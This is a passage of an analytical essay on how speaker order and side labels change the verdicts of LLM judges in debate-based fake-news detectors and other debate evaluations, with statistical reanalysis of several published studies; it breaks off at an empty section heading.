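Han and colleagues treat a score change of up to 5 points as strong consistency, and they point out that every flip fell within that band. This is a generous standard for a system that chooses between real and fake. If the Affirmative goes from winning 19–16 to losing 16–19, each side's score changes by only 3 points, but the verdict changes from real to fake. Even a unanimous reversal can fit within the band. If all five judges favour the Affirmative 4–3 in the first run and the Negative 4–3 in the second, the Affirmative goes from winning 20–15 to losing 15–20, and each side's score still changes by only 5 points.

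The table counts verdict flips separately. Of the 200 items, 183 (91.5%) kept the same verdict and a score within 5 points of the original when the speaker order was reversed, and 190 (95%) did so when the sides were renamed.

The small score changes do show that the flips happened in close debates. Say the Affirmative wins the first run with a points and loses the second with b. Its winning margin in the first run is 2a − 35, and the Negative's winning margin in the second is 35 − 2b. For a flip within the band, these add up to

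(2a − 35) + (35 − 2b) = 2(a − b) ≤ 10

The two winning margins therefore averaged at most 5 points, far less than the 15-point margin in the liquor debate. The five items whose scores moved by more than 5 points in the order test all kept their verdicts, presumably because one side was well ahead. If the system has to change some verdicts, it should change those with narrow margins.

Han and colleagues don't report the distribution of scores, so the flip rate on close debates is unknown. If 24 of the 200 debates were toss-ups, 12 flips is about what one would expect from deciding each of those twice by coin toss. If 80 were toss-ups, the system was fairly steady even on close debates.

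### How much of the 6% is noise

GPT-4o wrote the debaters' speeches and the experts' profiles at temperature 0.7, so a second run on the same item in the same order would produce different experts and speeches, and some close debates would probably end differently. Han and colleagues report no such run. The final judgement ran at temperature 0.0 according to the published paper and at 0.2 according to the earlier version, but the robustness test results are identical in both.

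Noise may well explain most of the flips. Renaming the sides seems a much milder change than reversing the debate, but it flipped three-quarters as many verdicts. This would make sense if most flips in both tests came from running the debate a second time. If about 5% of verdicts flip when the debate is rerun unchanged, that would account for both results. It would also be useful to know whether the same items flipped in both tests, since an item that flips under any change is probably near the threshold.

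Results from other systems make a rate like this plausible. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the accuracy of a three-agent panel on 120 items varied by about 3.3 points between repeated runs of the same setup. That is a net change of four items, so at least four verdicts changed, and more if some changes cancelled out. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) ran debates before an LLM judge ten times with different random seeds to find errors in GPT-4's answers. They measured performance with F2, which gives more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms. Averaged over three tasks, its standard deviation across runs was between 1.1 and 2.3 points, depending on the models, and it reached 5.5 on single tasks. These runs were at temperature 1, so they were probably noisier than Debate-to-Detect's.

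Overall scores can also hide noise in individual verdicts. Han and colleagues report an F1 of 81.94% for the unchanged system on FakeNewsDataset in one experiment and 81.55% in another. If these figures come from separate runs, the overall score was very stable, but many individual verdicts could still have changed between runs.

Without a baseline, the direction of the flips would have been the next best evidence. The imagined judges X and Y also changed 12 of 200 verdicts each, and only the direction of the changes showed that Y favoured the first side. For Debate-to-Detect, one would count the flipped items on which the side that spoke first won in both orders. A count of at least 10 out of 12, or at most 2, would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.04 for a 10 to 2 split), while a 9 to 3 split would be inconclusive (p ≈ 0.15). Han and colleagues report the number of flips among fake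 items and among real ones, but these counts don't show the direction, because a flipped fake item may have gone from "fake" to "real" or the other way.

So "robust" is fair if it means that, whatever caused the flips, reversing the order changes at most about a tenth of verdicts on items like these. The stronger claim that Debate-to-Detect has no order bias would require at least one more run of the same 200 items in the original order.

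### What the two tests may have missed

GPT-4o was much less stable in the pairwise swap tests of Shi and colleagues, where it changed 24% of its verdicts on general tasks. Possible reasons for the lower rate in Debate-to-Detect are that many news items may be easier to decide than a choice between two decent answers, and that the combined scores of five judges should be steadier than a single choice.

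Another possibility is that the judges never saw the order reversed. In the earlier version, the judges' prompts include the shared memory, which seems to be a summary rather than the full speeches. The instruction for producing this summary is to give the key points of "the Affirmative and Negative sides", in that order. The synopsis prompt and the judges' score format also put the Affirmative first. Since Han and colleagues changed only the speaking order, the Affirmative's case may have come first in the summary even when the Negative opened the debate. A judge that favoured whichever side came first would then have favoured the Affirmative in both runs, and its verdict would have stayed the same. The test measures the effect of speaking order on the whole system, which is what a user would care about, but it may be weak evidence about the judges' own position bias.

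If the Affirmative speaks first in every stage, the Negative speaks last before the judgement, so fully reversing the order changes both who opens and who closes the debate. Any advantage from speaking first and any advantage from speaking last would then partly cancel. Han and colleagues write that they reversed the "initial speaking order", but it is unclear whether they also reversed the later stages.

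The renaming test has a similar problem, because the new names went into all the prompts and may have changed the speeches too.

Han and colleagues call the new names neutral, which is also doubtful. "Supporter" sounds partisan, while "skeptic" suggests someone who checks things carefully. A skeptic may also have an easier job, since it only has to raise doubts, whereas the Negative has to argue that the item is fake. *More Debate, Same Evidence* uses "skeptic" for an agent told to look for contradictions and missing evidence. If GPT-4o associates the word with that kind of scrutiny, the new names could have introduced a bias that added to the old one or offset it. Two arbitrary names, each used for both sides in turn, would make a better test. The judges could still tell the sides apart, because their instructions explain what each side defends.

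Han and colleagues call the renaming a test of "lexical framing", but they did not change the wording of the news items. The 4.5% flip rate therefore does not show what would happen if a user phrased the same claim differently.

The robustness test also included none of the vague posts that people share on Weibo, which seem the most likely to produce close scores. Its 200 items came from FakeNewsDataset, from which Han and colleagues removed only the longest texts. Before their main experiments, they removed the longest texts from Weibo21 as well, along with posts that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as one labeled fake that reads in translation "The stock market is booming again." This cut Weibo21 from 5,751 items to 4,834. Accuracy was 82.17% on the reduced set and 78.79% on the full one.

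### Tests on other detectors

*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ED2D, a successor to Debate-to-Detect that adds a Wikipedia search during the free debate and keeps the rule that each pair of scores adds up to seven. On 448 claims reviewed by the fact-checking website Snopes, accuracy rose from 74.11% for Debate-to-Detect to 77.90% for ED2D. The paper's detection experiments did not test speaking order, names or wording. It would be wrong to apply the 6% from Debate-to-Detect to ED2D, because a debater with a source may be harder to beat from either position, or may gain more from using that source first.

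Even a few flips matter because ED2D shows users a debate transcript along with the verdict. A user who gets the wrong verdict on a close debate would also get a convincing case for it. In the same paper, transcripts with correct verdicts were about as persuasive as explanations by human experts. When the verdict was wrong, the transcripts could reinforce people's misconceptions, even alongside an accurate explanation written by a human.

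The main experiments on DebateCV, the detector that He and colleagues built, don't vary order, names or wording either. There are two reasons to expect such changes to affect its verdicts somewhat. First, the Affirmative always opens, and He and colleagues trained the Moderator on debates produced by the same procedure, so presumably none of its training debates were opened by the Negative. Second, the Moderator is a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and small models did poorly in the swap tests by Norman and colleagues.

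Training also made the Moderator less likely to return a neutral verdict. It cut the rate of wrong "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" verdicts from 26.2%, which He and colleagues attribute to the untrained Moderator's tendency to agree with both debaters, to 1.5%. This made the Moderator more accurate, but close debates that used to end in a neutral verdict may now end in "supported" or "refuted", and a small advantage from speaking first or last could decide which. He and colleagues ran at least five trials to test for statistical significance, so they may already have the data for a repeat-run baseline.

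In one of their examples, the claim was that Amy Coney Barrett "was confirmed" as a US Supreme Court Justice on October 26, 2020. The Negative argued that "confirmed" could refer to the day she took up her duties, which was October 27. The Moderator rejected this and correctly chose "supported". If the claim had mentioned the Senate's vote, the Negative could not have made this argument. A wording test on a detector would have to account for this, because clearer phrasing removes some arguments before the judge reads anything.

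*More Debate, Same Evidence* has the most thorough speaker-order test of a complete system, though its verdict comes from a fixed rule instead of an LLM judge. Its three agents, a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all run on GPT-5.5 Chat and decide whether the supplied evidence supports a claim. The study ran every claim in all six possible speaking orders.

| Dataset | Claims | Accuracy in worst order | Accuracy in best order | Difference (points) |
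|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 250 | 73.2% | 81.2% | 8.0 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 500 | 78.4% | 82.4% | 4.0 |
| Composed (four WiCE claims joined together) | 200 | 49.0% | 52.5% | 3.5 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | 250 | 81.6% | 84.0% | 2.4 |
| VitaminC (Wikipedia claims with subtle edits) | 250 | 84.0% | 86.0% | 2.0 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved text) | 500 | 65.2% | 66.8% | 1.6 |

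Some of these differences would appear even if order had no effect, because the best and worst of six runs always differ a little. If the 3.3 points between repeated runs on 120 items is a typical gap, noise alone would spread six runs on 250 claims by roughly 5 points. Only SciFact's spread is clearly larger than that. Its 8 points correspond to 20 claims, so at least 8% of verdicts changed between the worst order and the best, and probably more. On the other five datasets, the small differences in accuracy could mean that the panel's verdicts were stable, or that many verdicts changed but the effects on accuracy cancelled out.

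The study also tested the panel with anonymous speakers, which is the closest it came to testing the effect of names. Accuracy changed by at most one or two points on the three datasets used. The study didn't test reworded claims, but it did test reworded instructions for the agents. The best rewrite told the skeptic to accept valid paraphrases and to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. It corrected seven of 120 verdicts and made no correct verdict wrong, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant after adjusting for the number of rewrites tried.

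Chen and colleagues swapped the models of the two debaters, but the first debater's model also serves as the judge, so the swap changed the judge too. The average F2 over ten runs was 62.1 with GPT-4o mini first and Llama 3.1 70B second, and 71.0 with the two exchanged. The 9-point difference therefore can't be attributed to the order of the debaters.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* reports which way speaker order shifted verdicts but gives no figures for the size of the shift. The panel tended to side with whoever spoke first, finding claims unsupported when the skeptic opened and supported when the advocate did. If Debate-to-Detect works the same way, the side that opened the debate should have won both times in most of its 12 flips. Han and colleagues could check this from their existing results.

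## LLM judges reading recorded human debates

When Han and colleagues tested Debate-to-Detect, changing the order or the names could also change the speeches. Recorded debates between people avoid this problem because the speeches are fixed. Liu, Liu and He (2024) used such debates in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* to separate the effects of the option order in the judge's instructions, the side labels, and which side speaks last. Their judges were November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since superseded.

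### The debates and the prompt

The debates come from debate.org, a now-closed website where two users argued for and against a proposition in writing and other users voted. According to *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024), which used the same collection, voters had to say which side made the more convincing arguments and which side they agreed with before and after the debate. Liu and colleagues counted only the votes on which side was more convincing. They kept only debates with three to five rounds, no forfeits, and a winning margin of more than two votes. The margin requirement removed many close debates, where judges tend to change their verdicts most, so the effects might have been larger on an unfiltered sample.

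Each prompt contains the whole debate in its original order, with a label such as "A" or "B" before each speech. Instructions after the debate tell the judge to give only the winner's label, and explain that "A" means user A wins and "B" means user B wins. To test option order, Liu and colleagues changed which label these instructions mention first. To test side labels, they swapped the labels, so that Pro became B and Con became A. The speeches stayed the same in both tests.

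The Con side speaks last in about 78% of the debates on the site and also wins more often than Pro. In a random sample, it would be hard to tell a judge's preference for Con from a preference for the last speaker. Liu and colleagues therefore built a balanced set of 1,300 debates with four equally common cases: Pro starts and wins, Pro starts and loses, Con starts and wins, and Con starts and loses. A judge that always agreed with the audience would pick Pro in half of these debates and the last speaker in half.

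### Option order

GPT-3.5 favoured the side listed second in the instructions. Liu and colleagues compared its verdicts when Pro was always listed first with those when the order was random. With the labels A and B, the verdict differed in 111 debates, and in 86 of those Con won only under the fixed order. Randomizing swaps the order in about half the debates, so swapping it in all of them should have roughly twice the net effect. By that estimate, moving Con from first to second place raised its share of wins by about 9 percentage points with the labels A/B and by 29 with P/C. GPT-4 also favoured the side listed second, by about 5 to 8 points depending on the labels.

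### Side labels

If swapping the labels changes the winner, the judge picked the same label both times, so these flips show which label it is biased toward.

| Labels exchanged | GPT-3.5: verdicts changed | GPT-4: verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 237 (178 favoured B, 59 favoured A) | 40 (36 favoured B, 4 favoured A) |
| P and C | 265 (166 favoured P, 99 favoured C) | 140 (134 favoured C, 6 favoured P) |
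| 1 and −1 | 589 (556 favoured −1, 33 favoured 1) | 177 (166 favoured −1, 11 favoured 1) |
| Pro and Con | 445 (298 favoured Con, 147 favoured Pro) | 587 (581 favoured Con, 6 favoured Pro) |

Liu and colleagues don't report how often verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun, but most of these splits are far too uneven to be noise. GPT-4 changed 3% of its verdicts when the sides were labeled A and B, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5, but it changed 45% when they were labeled Pro and Con.

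Swapping the Pro and Con labels attaches "Con" to the side arguing for the proposition, and the speeches usually reveal which side that is. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could confuse a model, but a preference for the word "Con" explains GPT-4's result better. A confused judge that answered by stance instead of by label should have answered "Pro" both before and after the swap in many debates where it preferred the Pro case. GPT-4 did that only six times.

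GPT-3.5 showed little preference between M and N, which are neighbours in the alphabet like A and B but don't usually mark a sequence. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the A/B preference to how people conventionally use A and B. It is less obvious why a judge would prefer −1 to 1.

The choice of labels also affected agreement with the audience. On 1,500 debates sampled in their natural proportions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 82.04% with A/B to 72.08% with 1/−1, its worst labels. GPT-4 was most accurate with 1/−1, at 86.22%, and least accurate with Pro/Con, at 79.72%. The verdicts changed more than these differences in accuracy suggest. On the same kind of sample, exchanging 1 and −1 raised the number of debates GPT-3.5 awarded to Pro from 340 to 943. The renaming test on Debate-to-Detect changed 4.5% of verdicts, but it used only one new pair of names, and other pairs might have had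 a much larger effect.

Liu and colleagues also asked the judges to name the loser instead of the winner. GPT-4's accuracy with A/B labels fell from 84.49% to 80.94%. GPT-3.5's fell to 37.72%, which is worse than guessing, presumably because it often named the winner anyway.

### The side that speaks last

With A/B labels, GPT-3.5 chose the side that spoke last in 816 of 1,284 verdicts (64%), although the audience had favoured that side in only half of these debates. It chose Pro 389 times and Con 253 times when Pro spoke last, and Pro 215 times and Con 427 times when Con spoke last. GPT-4 chose the closing side 55% of the time. With other labels, GPT-3.5 chose the closing side 63% to 67% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 53% to 54% of the time. GPT-3.5 gave most debates to Con when the labels were 1 and −1, but Pro still won 238 times when it spoke last and only 70 times when Con did.

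The evidence for a bias is weaker here than in the other two tests. Liu and colleagues could change the labels and the option order within one debate, but they could not change which side closed a recorded debate, so they compared debates that Pro closed with different debates that Con closed. The closing side may also have made the better case, because it replied to its opponent in every round. The second player similarly won more often in the pixel game of Irving and colleagues.

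Balancing the sample by audience verdict only partly deals with this. If closing sides argue better on average, their wins would include more one-sided debates than their losses, and a judge that makes mistakes mainly in close debates would pick them more than half the time even without bias. But if the audience overrates the last speaker, some of the closing sides it voted for had the weaker case. An impartial judge would then pick the closing side less than half the time, and 64% and 55% would understate the models' bias. GPT-3.5 favored the closing side much more than GPT-4 did on the same speeches, which suggests that at least some of its preference came from the model.

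### Audience votes as the correct answer

On 6,058 debates, a rule that always picks the closing side agrees with the audience 67.53% of the time. LLaMA2-70B, an open model that Liu and colleagues also tested, agreed with the audience 65.69% of the time on the 1,500-debate sample. On data like this, a judge that shares the audience's lean toward the closing side gains accuracy from it.

The size of the gain can be estimated. Let a be the judge's accuracy on debates that the closing side won and b its accuracy on debates that the opening side won. Then

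accuracy on balanced data = (a + b)/2

accuracy on natural data ≈ 0.675a + 0.325b

The second exceeds the first by about 0.175(a − b). On the balanced set, the share of debates in which the judge picks the closing side is (a + 1 − b)/2. This share is 0.64 for GPT-3.5, so a − b is about 0.27 and the difference is nearly 5 percentage points. For GPT-4, the difference is just under 2 points. These estimates assume that a and b are the same in both samples.

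A preference for a label can also raise accuracy if it matches the data. Con won about 60% of the debates in the natural sample. On the balanced set, where Con won half the debates, GPT-4 picked Con 50% of the time with A/B, 60% with 1/−1 and 72% with Pro/Con. Its accuracy on the natural sample was highest with 1/−1, which may be partly because its bias with those labels happened to match the data. A developer who chose labels by accuracy on that sample alone would have picked 1/−1.

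Liu and colleagues conclude that the models exceeded human performance. Two of the researchers each judged 75 debates and agreed with the audience on 77% and 79% of them, while GPT-4 agreed on 84% of the same set. GPT-4 therefore matched the audience on four more debates than the better human did. This difference could also mean that GPT-4 shared more of the audience's habits, since a person who deliberately gave no extra credit for the last word would score lower on this measure.

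### Longer debates and newer models

To check their results on other material, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a balanced set of 52 debates from IQ2, a collection of spoken debates with a host and an audience. These average more than 17,000 words, about 11 times the length of the debates from debate.org. On these long transcripts, the label and the option order together almost entirely determined the verdict. When the Con side was called B and came second in the instructions, GPT-4 chose it as the winner in 49 of the 52 debates. Con won 18 when it had only the label B or only the second position, and two when it was called A and came first. In a separate run, the closing side won 30 of the 52, too few to establish a preference for the last speaker.

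*Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) found a stronger pattern with a slightly later GPT-4. The study used 22 debates from international student competitions, in which two teams argue for the motion and two against. The two "opening" teams give the first four speeches and the two "closing" teams give the last four. GPT-4 judged each debate three times and picked a closing team in all 66 trials. It picked the team that spoke last in 56 of them, compared with the 10 or 11 or so expected from the decisions of the competitions' own judges.

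GPT-4 picked an actual winner in 35% of trials. Most of these debates had two winning teams out of four, so random guessing would have been right 43% of the time. Liang and colleagues suspect that when all the teams argue well, the last one looks more convincing because no one has refuted it. The team that speaks last may also have been last in the prompt's list of teams, so option order could have contributed. When Liang and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 analyse one speech at a time and combined the analyses, its choices were spread fairly evenly over the four teams, and 52% of them were right. But always picking the opening team against the motion would have been right in 16 of the 22 debates, or 73%.

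Liu and colleagues warn that later models may not share the biases they found, and no one seems to have repeated their three tests on newer models. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 32 competition debates in the same four-team format, but didn't vary the order or the labels. All three models misplaced teams by about one rank on average. If that figure is an average per team, a random ranking would do only slightly worse, at 1.25. These models are also dated now. Pairwise judges became much less sensitive to order between 2024 and 2026, so it would be a mistake to apply Liu and colleagues' percentages to a current judge. The direction of the bias may also differ, since Carro and colleagues found that open models judging simultaneous AI debates favoured the argument shown first.

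### Ranking arguments instead of choosing a winner

An alternative to audience votes is to calculate how strong each argument should be from the way the arguments attack and support one another. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, did this with a formal method called QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate). They gave every argument a starting strength of 0.5, which supporting arguments raise and attacking arguments lower. Under the standard formula, an argument with one attacker of strength s and no supporters ends up at

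0.5 × (1 − s)

If no argument rebuts the attacking argument, s is 0.5 and the first argument's strength drops to 0.25. If a third argument rebuts the attacking one, s falls to 0.25 and the first argument's strength rises to 0.375. The formula does not use speaking order, so reordering a debate leaves every strength unchanged.

Sanayei and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B to rank the arguments in 19 short online debates and in the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury. The models saw the arguments in their original order but not the links between them. The researchers compared the models' rankings with QuAD's using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. On the online debates, the correlation averaged 0.11 with plain instructions and 0.46 when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step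 reasoning.

Agreement also depended on an argument's position in the debate. From the earliest quarter of arguments to the latest, the correlations were 0.18, 0.31, −0.04 and 0.19 with plain instructions, and 0.41, 0.72, 0.67 and 0.51 with worked examples. The debates averaged 13 arguments, so each quarter had only about three, and I wouldn't read much into any single figure.

 

A low correlation in these results means that a model ranked the arguments in that part of the debate badly. It doesn't show whether the model ranked them too high or too low, so it doesn't measure a preference for the last speaker. A model could also pick the right winner despite misplacing several middling arguments, or the wrong winner despite ranking most arguments well.

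Sanayei and colleagues then retested Llama 3 70B with the arguments in five random orders that respected the direction of the links between them. With worked examples, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. With plain instructions, it fell from 0.04 to −0.14 on the online debates but hardly changed on the play. They conclude that the model relied on the natural flow of the conversation. Part of the drop may come from lost context, because a remark can become hard to understand when it no longer directly follows the one it answers.

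QuAD also favors arguments made late in a debate. An argument that nobody attacks keeps at least its starting strength of 0.5, and opponents have the least chance to attack the final arguments. Because every argument starts at the same strength, a false argument that nobody attacks also scores higher than a true one that meets an unanswered objection.

### Convincing arguments and true claims

In the sample debate that Liu and colleagues print, two users argue about whether morality is possible without God. Voters could say who argued better, but no one can look up the correct answer. The same is true of most competition motions, such as whether protest movements should work with religious institutions. When a new label reverses an LLM judge's verdict on such a debate, the judge is at fault because the speeches are identical, but this doesn't show which verdict was right.

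A debate-based detector could give wrong verdicts even if its judge matched the audience perfectly. If the Affirmative in the Nigeria debate had not mentioned that the 36% figure dated from 2008, the Negative might have deserved to win by debate.org's standards, but "refuted" would still have been the wrong verdict on the claim.

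## AI debates with known answers, judged by models and by people

When a debate question has a known answer, researchers can count wrong verdicts as well as changed ones. Khan and colleagues did so in 2024 with reading-comprehension questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Each debater defended one of two answers and could support it with verified quotations from the text. The judge saw no other part of the text and would have done little better than guess without a debate, so its verdict depended almost entirely on the speeches.

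Later researchers have often followed Khan and colleagues in showing the judge each debate in both orders. This keeps position bias from favouring the correct answer, but readers need the accuracy for each order separately to see the bias.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims that people dispute. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether each of 121 claims about Covid-19 was true, and both could cite sources. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. Over 448 sessions, their accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. When a single adviser argued for an assigned side instead, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Language models also judged claims about Covid-19 and the climate. On Covid-19, models without a persona were right 69.8% of the time,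 about as often as the people, while models told to take on a particular person's background and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

This design makes it hard to test how speaker order affects human judges. In each round, debater A spoke first, then debater B, and then the judge could question either of them. The judge asked the first question after reading A and then B, and that question shaped what both debaters wrote next. Swapping the speeches afterwards would separate the questions from what prompted them. The same person also couldn't judge the claim afresh, so a researcher would need a new session with a different judge. A language model can read both versions with no memory of the first, so the best evidence on order comes from model judges.

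### The same speeches in both orders

Carro and colleagues ran the clearest test in their 2026 experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government supported exploratory research and lost interest when it concluded that the flights weren't viable.

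Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debater with the false statement also had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the first round, one side cited Concorde, and the other argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The two sides wrote their speeches simultaneously, so Carro and colleagues could swap the order of the speeches in every round.

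Because models already have a good deal of information about Concorde, the researchers gave many judges a general belief in the prompt so that some would start out wrong. Half of these judges received a true belief, for example that people have developed supersonic aircraft, and half its opposite. The researchers told each judge to answer from this perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

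The table shows accuracy for judges with the true belief and, for two models, for judges with no supplied belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | Correct argument first | Correct argument second | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, true belief | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, true belief | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% | 33.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, true belief | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% | 65.5 |
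| Claude Sonnet 4, true belief | 91.4% | 90.9% | 96.0% | −5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no belief | 74.4% | 83.3% | 42.4% | 40.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, no belief | 72.3% | 67.7% | 27.3% | 40.4 |

The three open models all favoured the argument shown first. Because the judge had to pick one of two statements, the last column also gives its directional bias, and its flip rate must be at least that large. Gemma with a true belief therefore changed its verdict on at least 65.5% of the claims when the speeches were swapped, more than random error alone could explain. Random error was probably small, because Carro and colleagues measured the open models' preferences by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the two statements.

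Gemma was right in both speaker orders on at most 29.3% of the claims. Its average accuracy over the two orders was 62.0%, which on its own would suggest a mediocre judge that the debate had slightly helped or hurt.

Judges with a false belief were much less accurate overall, but they also did better when the correct argument came first. In that order, Llama's accuracy rose from 25.2% before the debate to 45.8% after it. Its average across both orders was 32.5%, which implies that accuracy fell to about 19% when the correct argument came second. Whether the debate corrected Llama's false belief or reinforced it therefore depended on which speech came first. Qwen's accuracy fell in both orders, from 44.7% to 21.9% when the correct argument came first and to 5.1% when it came second.

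Gemma's average confidence stayed between 93.5 and 99.9 out of 100 in every condition, even where most of its answers were wrong. Low confidence helped identify many of the unstable verdicts in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, but a developer using Gemma would find almost no low-confidence verdicts to check.

### How much of the damage comes from order

Carro and colleagues found that none of the three open models gained significantly from debate on average. They attribute the losses mainly to debates in which the correct argument came second, but simple algebra shows that this explanation fits Llama's results better than Gemma's.

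Let a be a judge's accuracy before the debate. Suppose the debate does nothing except make the judge pick whichever side comes first on a share q of the claims, regardless of what it thought before. Then

accuracy with the correct argument first = a + q(1 − a)

accuracy with the correct argument second = a − qa

average accuracy = a − q(a − 1/2)

The difference between the first two lines is q. If the judge was right more than half the time before the debate, its average accuracy must fall, because it had more correct answers to get wrong than wrong answers to correct. Position bias can therefore make it look as if the debaters misled the judge when the judge has only stopped using its prior knowledge.

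For Llama without a supplied belief, a is 74.4% and q is 40.9%. The formulas predict accuracy of 84.9% with the correct argument first, 44.0% with it second, and 64.4% on average. The actual figures were 83.3%, 42.4% and 62.8%. A preference for the first argument would produce a decline about as large as Llama's, and these three figures provide no evidence that Llama learned much from the debates or that the false side was especially persuasive.

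Gemma started at 72.3% and had nearly the same q, so the formulas predict 83.5% and 43.1%. It reached only 67.7% and 27.3%, almost 16 points lower in each order. Even with the correct argument first, it did worse after the debate than before. Something in the debates besides the order hurt Gemma, so removing the position bias would still leave a judge that did better without the debate.

This calculation assumes that the pre-debate accuracy is unbiased. However, the pre-debate question also listed two statements, so a preference for the first option could have affected that accuracy too.

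The effect of statement numbering can also be confused with the effect of speech order. In the example that Carro and colleagues print, Debater 1 comes first and argues for Statement 1. If the numbers stay with the positions when the speeches are swapped, the correct side changes both its number and its place, and the statement printed first in the question may change too. A judge biased toward the label "Statement 1", much as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were biased toward certain labels on recorded debates, would then look the same as one biased toward the first speech. Renumbering the statements without moving the speeches would separate the two biases.

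Either explanation would concern the developer of a small detector. DebateCV's Moderator also runs on Llama 3.1 8B. Its training and its sequential debates may have changed its preferences a good deal, but a test of whether speaker order affects its verdicts seems overdue.

### Larger models and the limits of the comparison

Speaker order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts in the same debates. With a true belief, it was right on 90 of 99 claims when the correct argument came first and on 95 when it came second. With a false belief, it was right on seven when the correct argument came first and on nine when it came second. If it had any preference, it was a slight one for the second argument.

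But the supplied beliefs left little room for an order effect, which can only appear on claims where the judge might decide either way. Claude nearly always followed the belief it was given, so it was right about 93% of the time with a true belief and 8% with a false one. Without a supplied belief, its accuracy after the debates was 78.95%, which leaves more room for an order effect, but Carro and colleagues don't report the figures for each order in that condition. They don't report figures by order for their other four proprietary judges either.

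The averages still set an upper limit. Every flip includes one wrong verdict, so the flip rate can't exceed twice the error rate:

F ≤ 2 × (1 − average accuracy)

Applied to the published averages, this gives the following limits, which are slightly approximate where a few judgments are missing.

| Judge | Accuracy, no belief | Highest possible flip rate | Accuracy, true belief | Highest possible flip rate |
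|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.95% | 42% | 93.43% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 84.85% | 30% | 94.95% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.40% | 19% | 99.49% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.33% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.96% | 8% | 100% | 0% |

Neither Gemini 3 Flash nor GPT-5.2 can have had a preference close to Llama's 41 points in any condition. For GPT-4o and Claude without a supplied belief, the limits are loose enough to allow a moderate order effect.

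Even the tight limits don't necessarily apply to a working detector. Gemini 3 Flash judged 92.93% of the claims correctly before reading any of the debate, probably because the facts were in its training data. When the training data already settles a claim, such as whether Concorde flew, speaker order should make little difference. A detector is most useful for claims that the judge can't settle that way, such as yesterday's news. There its position is closer to that of Khan and colleagues' judges, who had only what the debaters told them. I expect more verdicts to flip in that setting, though nobody seems to have published the comparison for current models.

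Knowing the answers didn't help the small models much, however. Llama and Gemma answered nearly three-quarters of the questions correctly before the debate, yet their verdicts followed the speaking order on at least 40% of them. So knowing the answers can't fully explain the larger models' stability. The larger models may also be harder to sway from answers they know, or better at comparing the speeches.

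Carro and colleagues also recruited human judges, and debate raised the accuracy of 92 of them from 41.3% to 57.6%. They don't report this result separately for each speaker order. With about 46 people per order, only a difference of about 20 points would be distinguishable from chance. But more than 300 people judged a statement after reading a debate about it, including those who then discussed the claim with others. If both orders are well represented among them, the published data could already support a reasonable test of order in human judges across many claims.

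### First argument or second speaker

The same group's 2025 study found the opposite bias, with judges favouring the second speaker in sequential debates. Carro and colleagues conclude from the two results that position bias depends on both the format and the judge. The topics also differed, with the earlier study using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion and the later one using facts.

Part of the disagreement disappears once one asks what each experiment varied. The simultaneous test measures only the judge's preference for the first speech, b. The sequential one also includes the benefit of being able to reply, c. With both in percentage points and treated as simply additive, the second speaker's net advantage is

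c − b

Both results could then be true of one and the same judge, provided that c is larger than b.

That proviso is hard to meet with the small models' numbers. Llama's b was about 41 points without a supplied belief. In Irving and colleagues' pixel game, moving second gained the honest player at most 14 points. Replying may help more in text debates than in the pixel game, but 41 points is a lot to make up. It seems more likely that the judges in the earlier study favored the first argument less strongly, or that an unanswered last speech in a sequential transcript changes how a judge reads the debate.

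The second idea fits the recorded human debates, which were also sequential and in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaned towards the closing side. But the panel in *More Debate, Same Evidence* sided with whoever opened, although its agents also spoke in turn. The panel had no separate judge, so this isn't a clean counterexample, but it does make it too simple to say that sequential debates favour the last speaker.

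The size of the effect clearly depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and the three open models read debates by the same debaters on the same claims, and only the open models changed their verdicts much. There is less evidence on whether the topic matters. Order might have a larger effect on a moral dilemma, where the judge has no fact to rely on, but that gives no reason to expect the effect to change direction.

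Settling this would require the same judges to read sequential and simultaneous debates about the same claims, with both speaking orders for the sequential debates and both presentation orders for the simultaneous ones. Until someone does this, I think the direction of the order effect depends mostly on the debate format and its size mostly on the judge, though I'm not very confident about the role of format.

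### People judging detective stories

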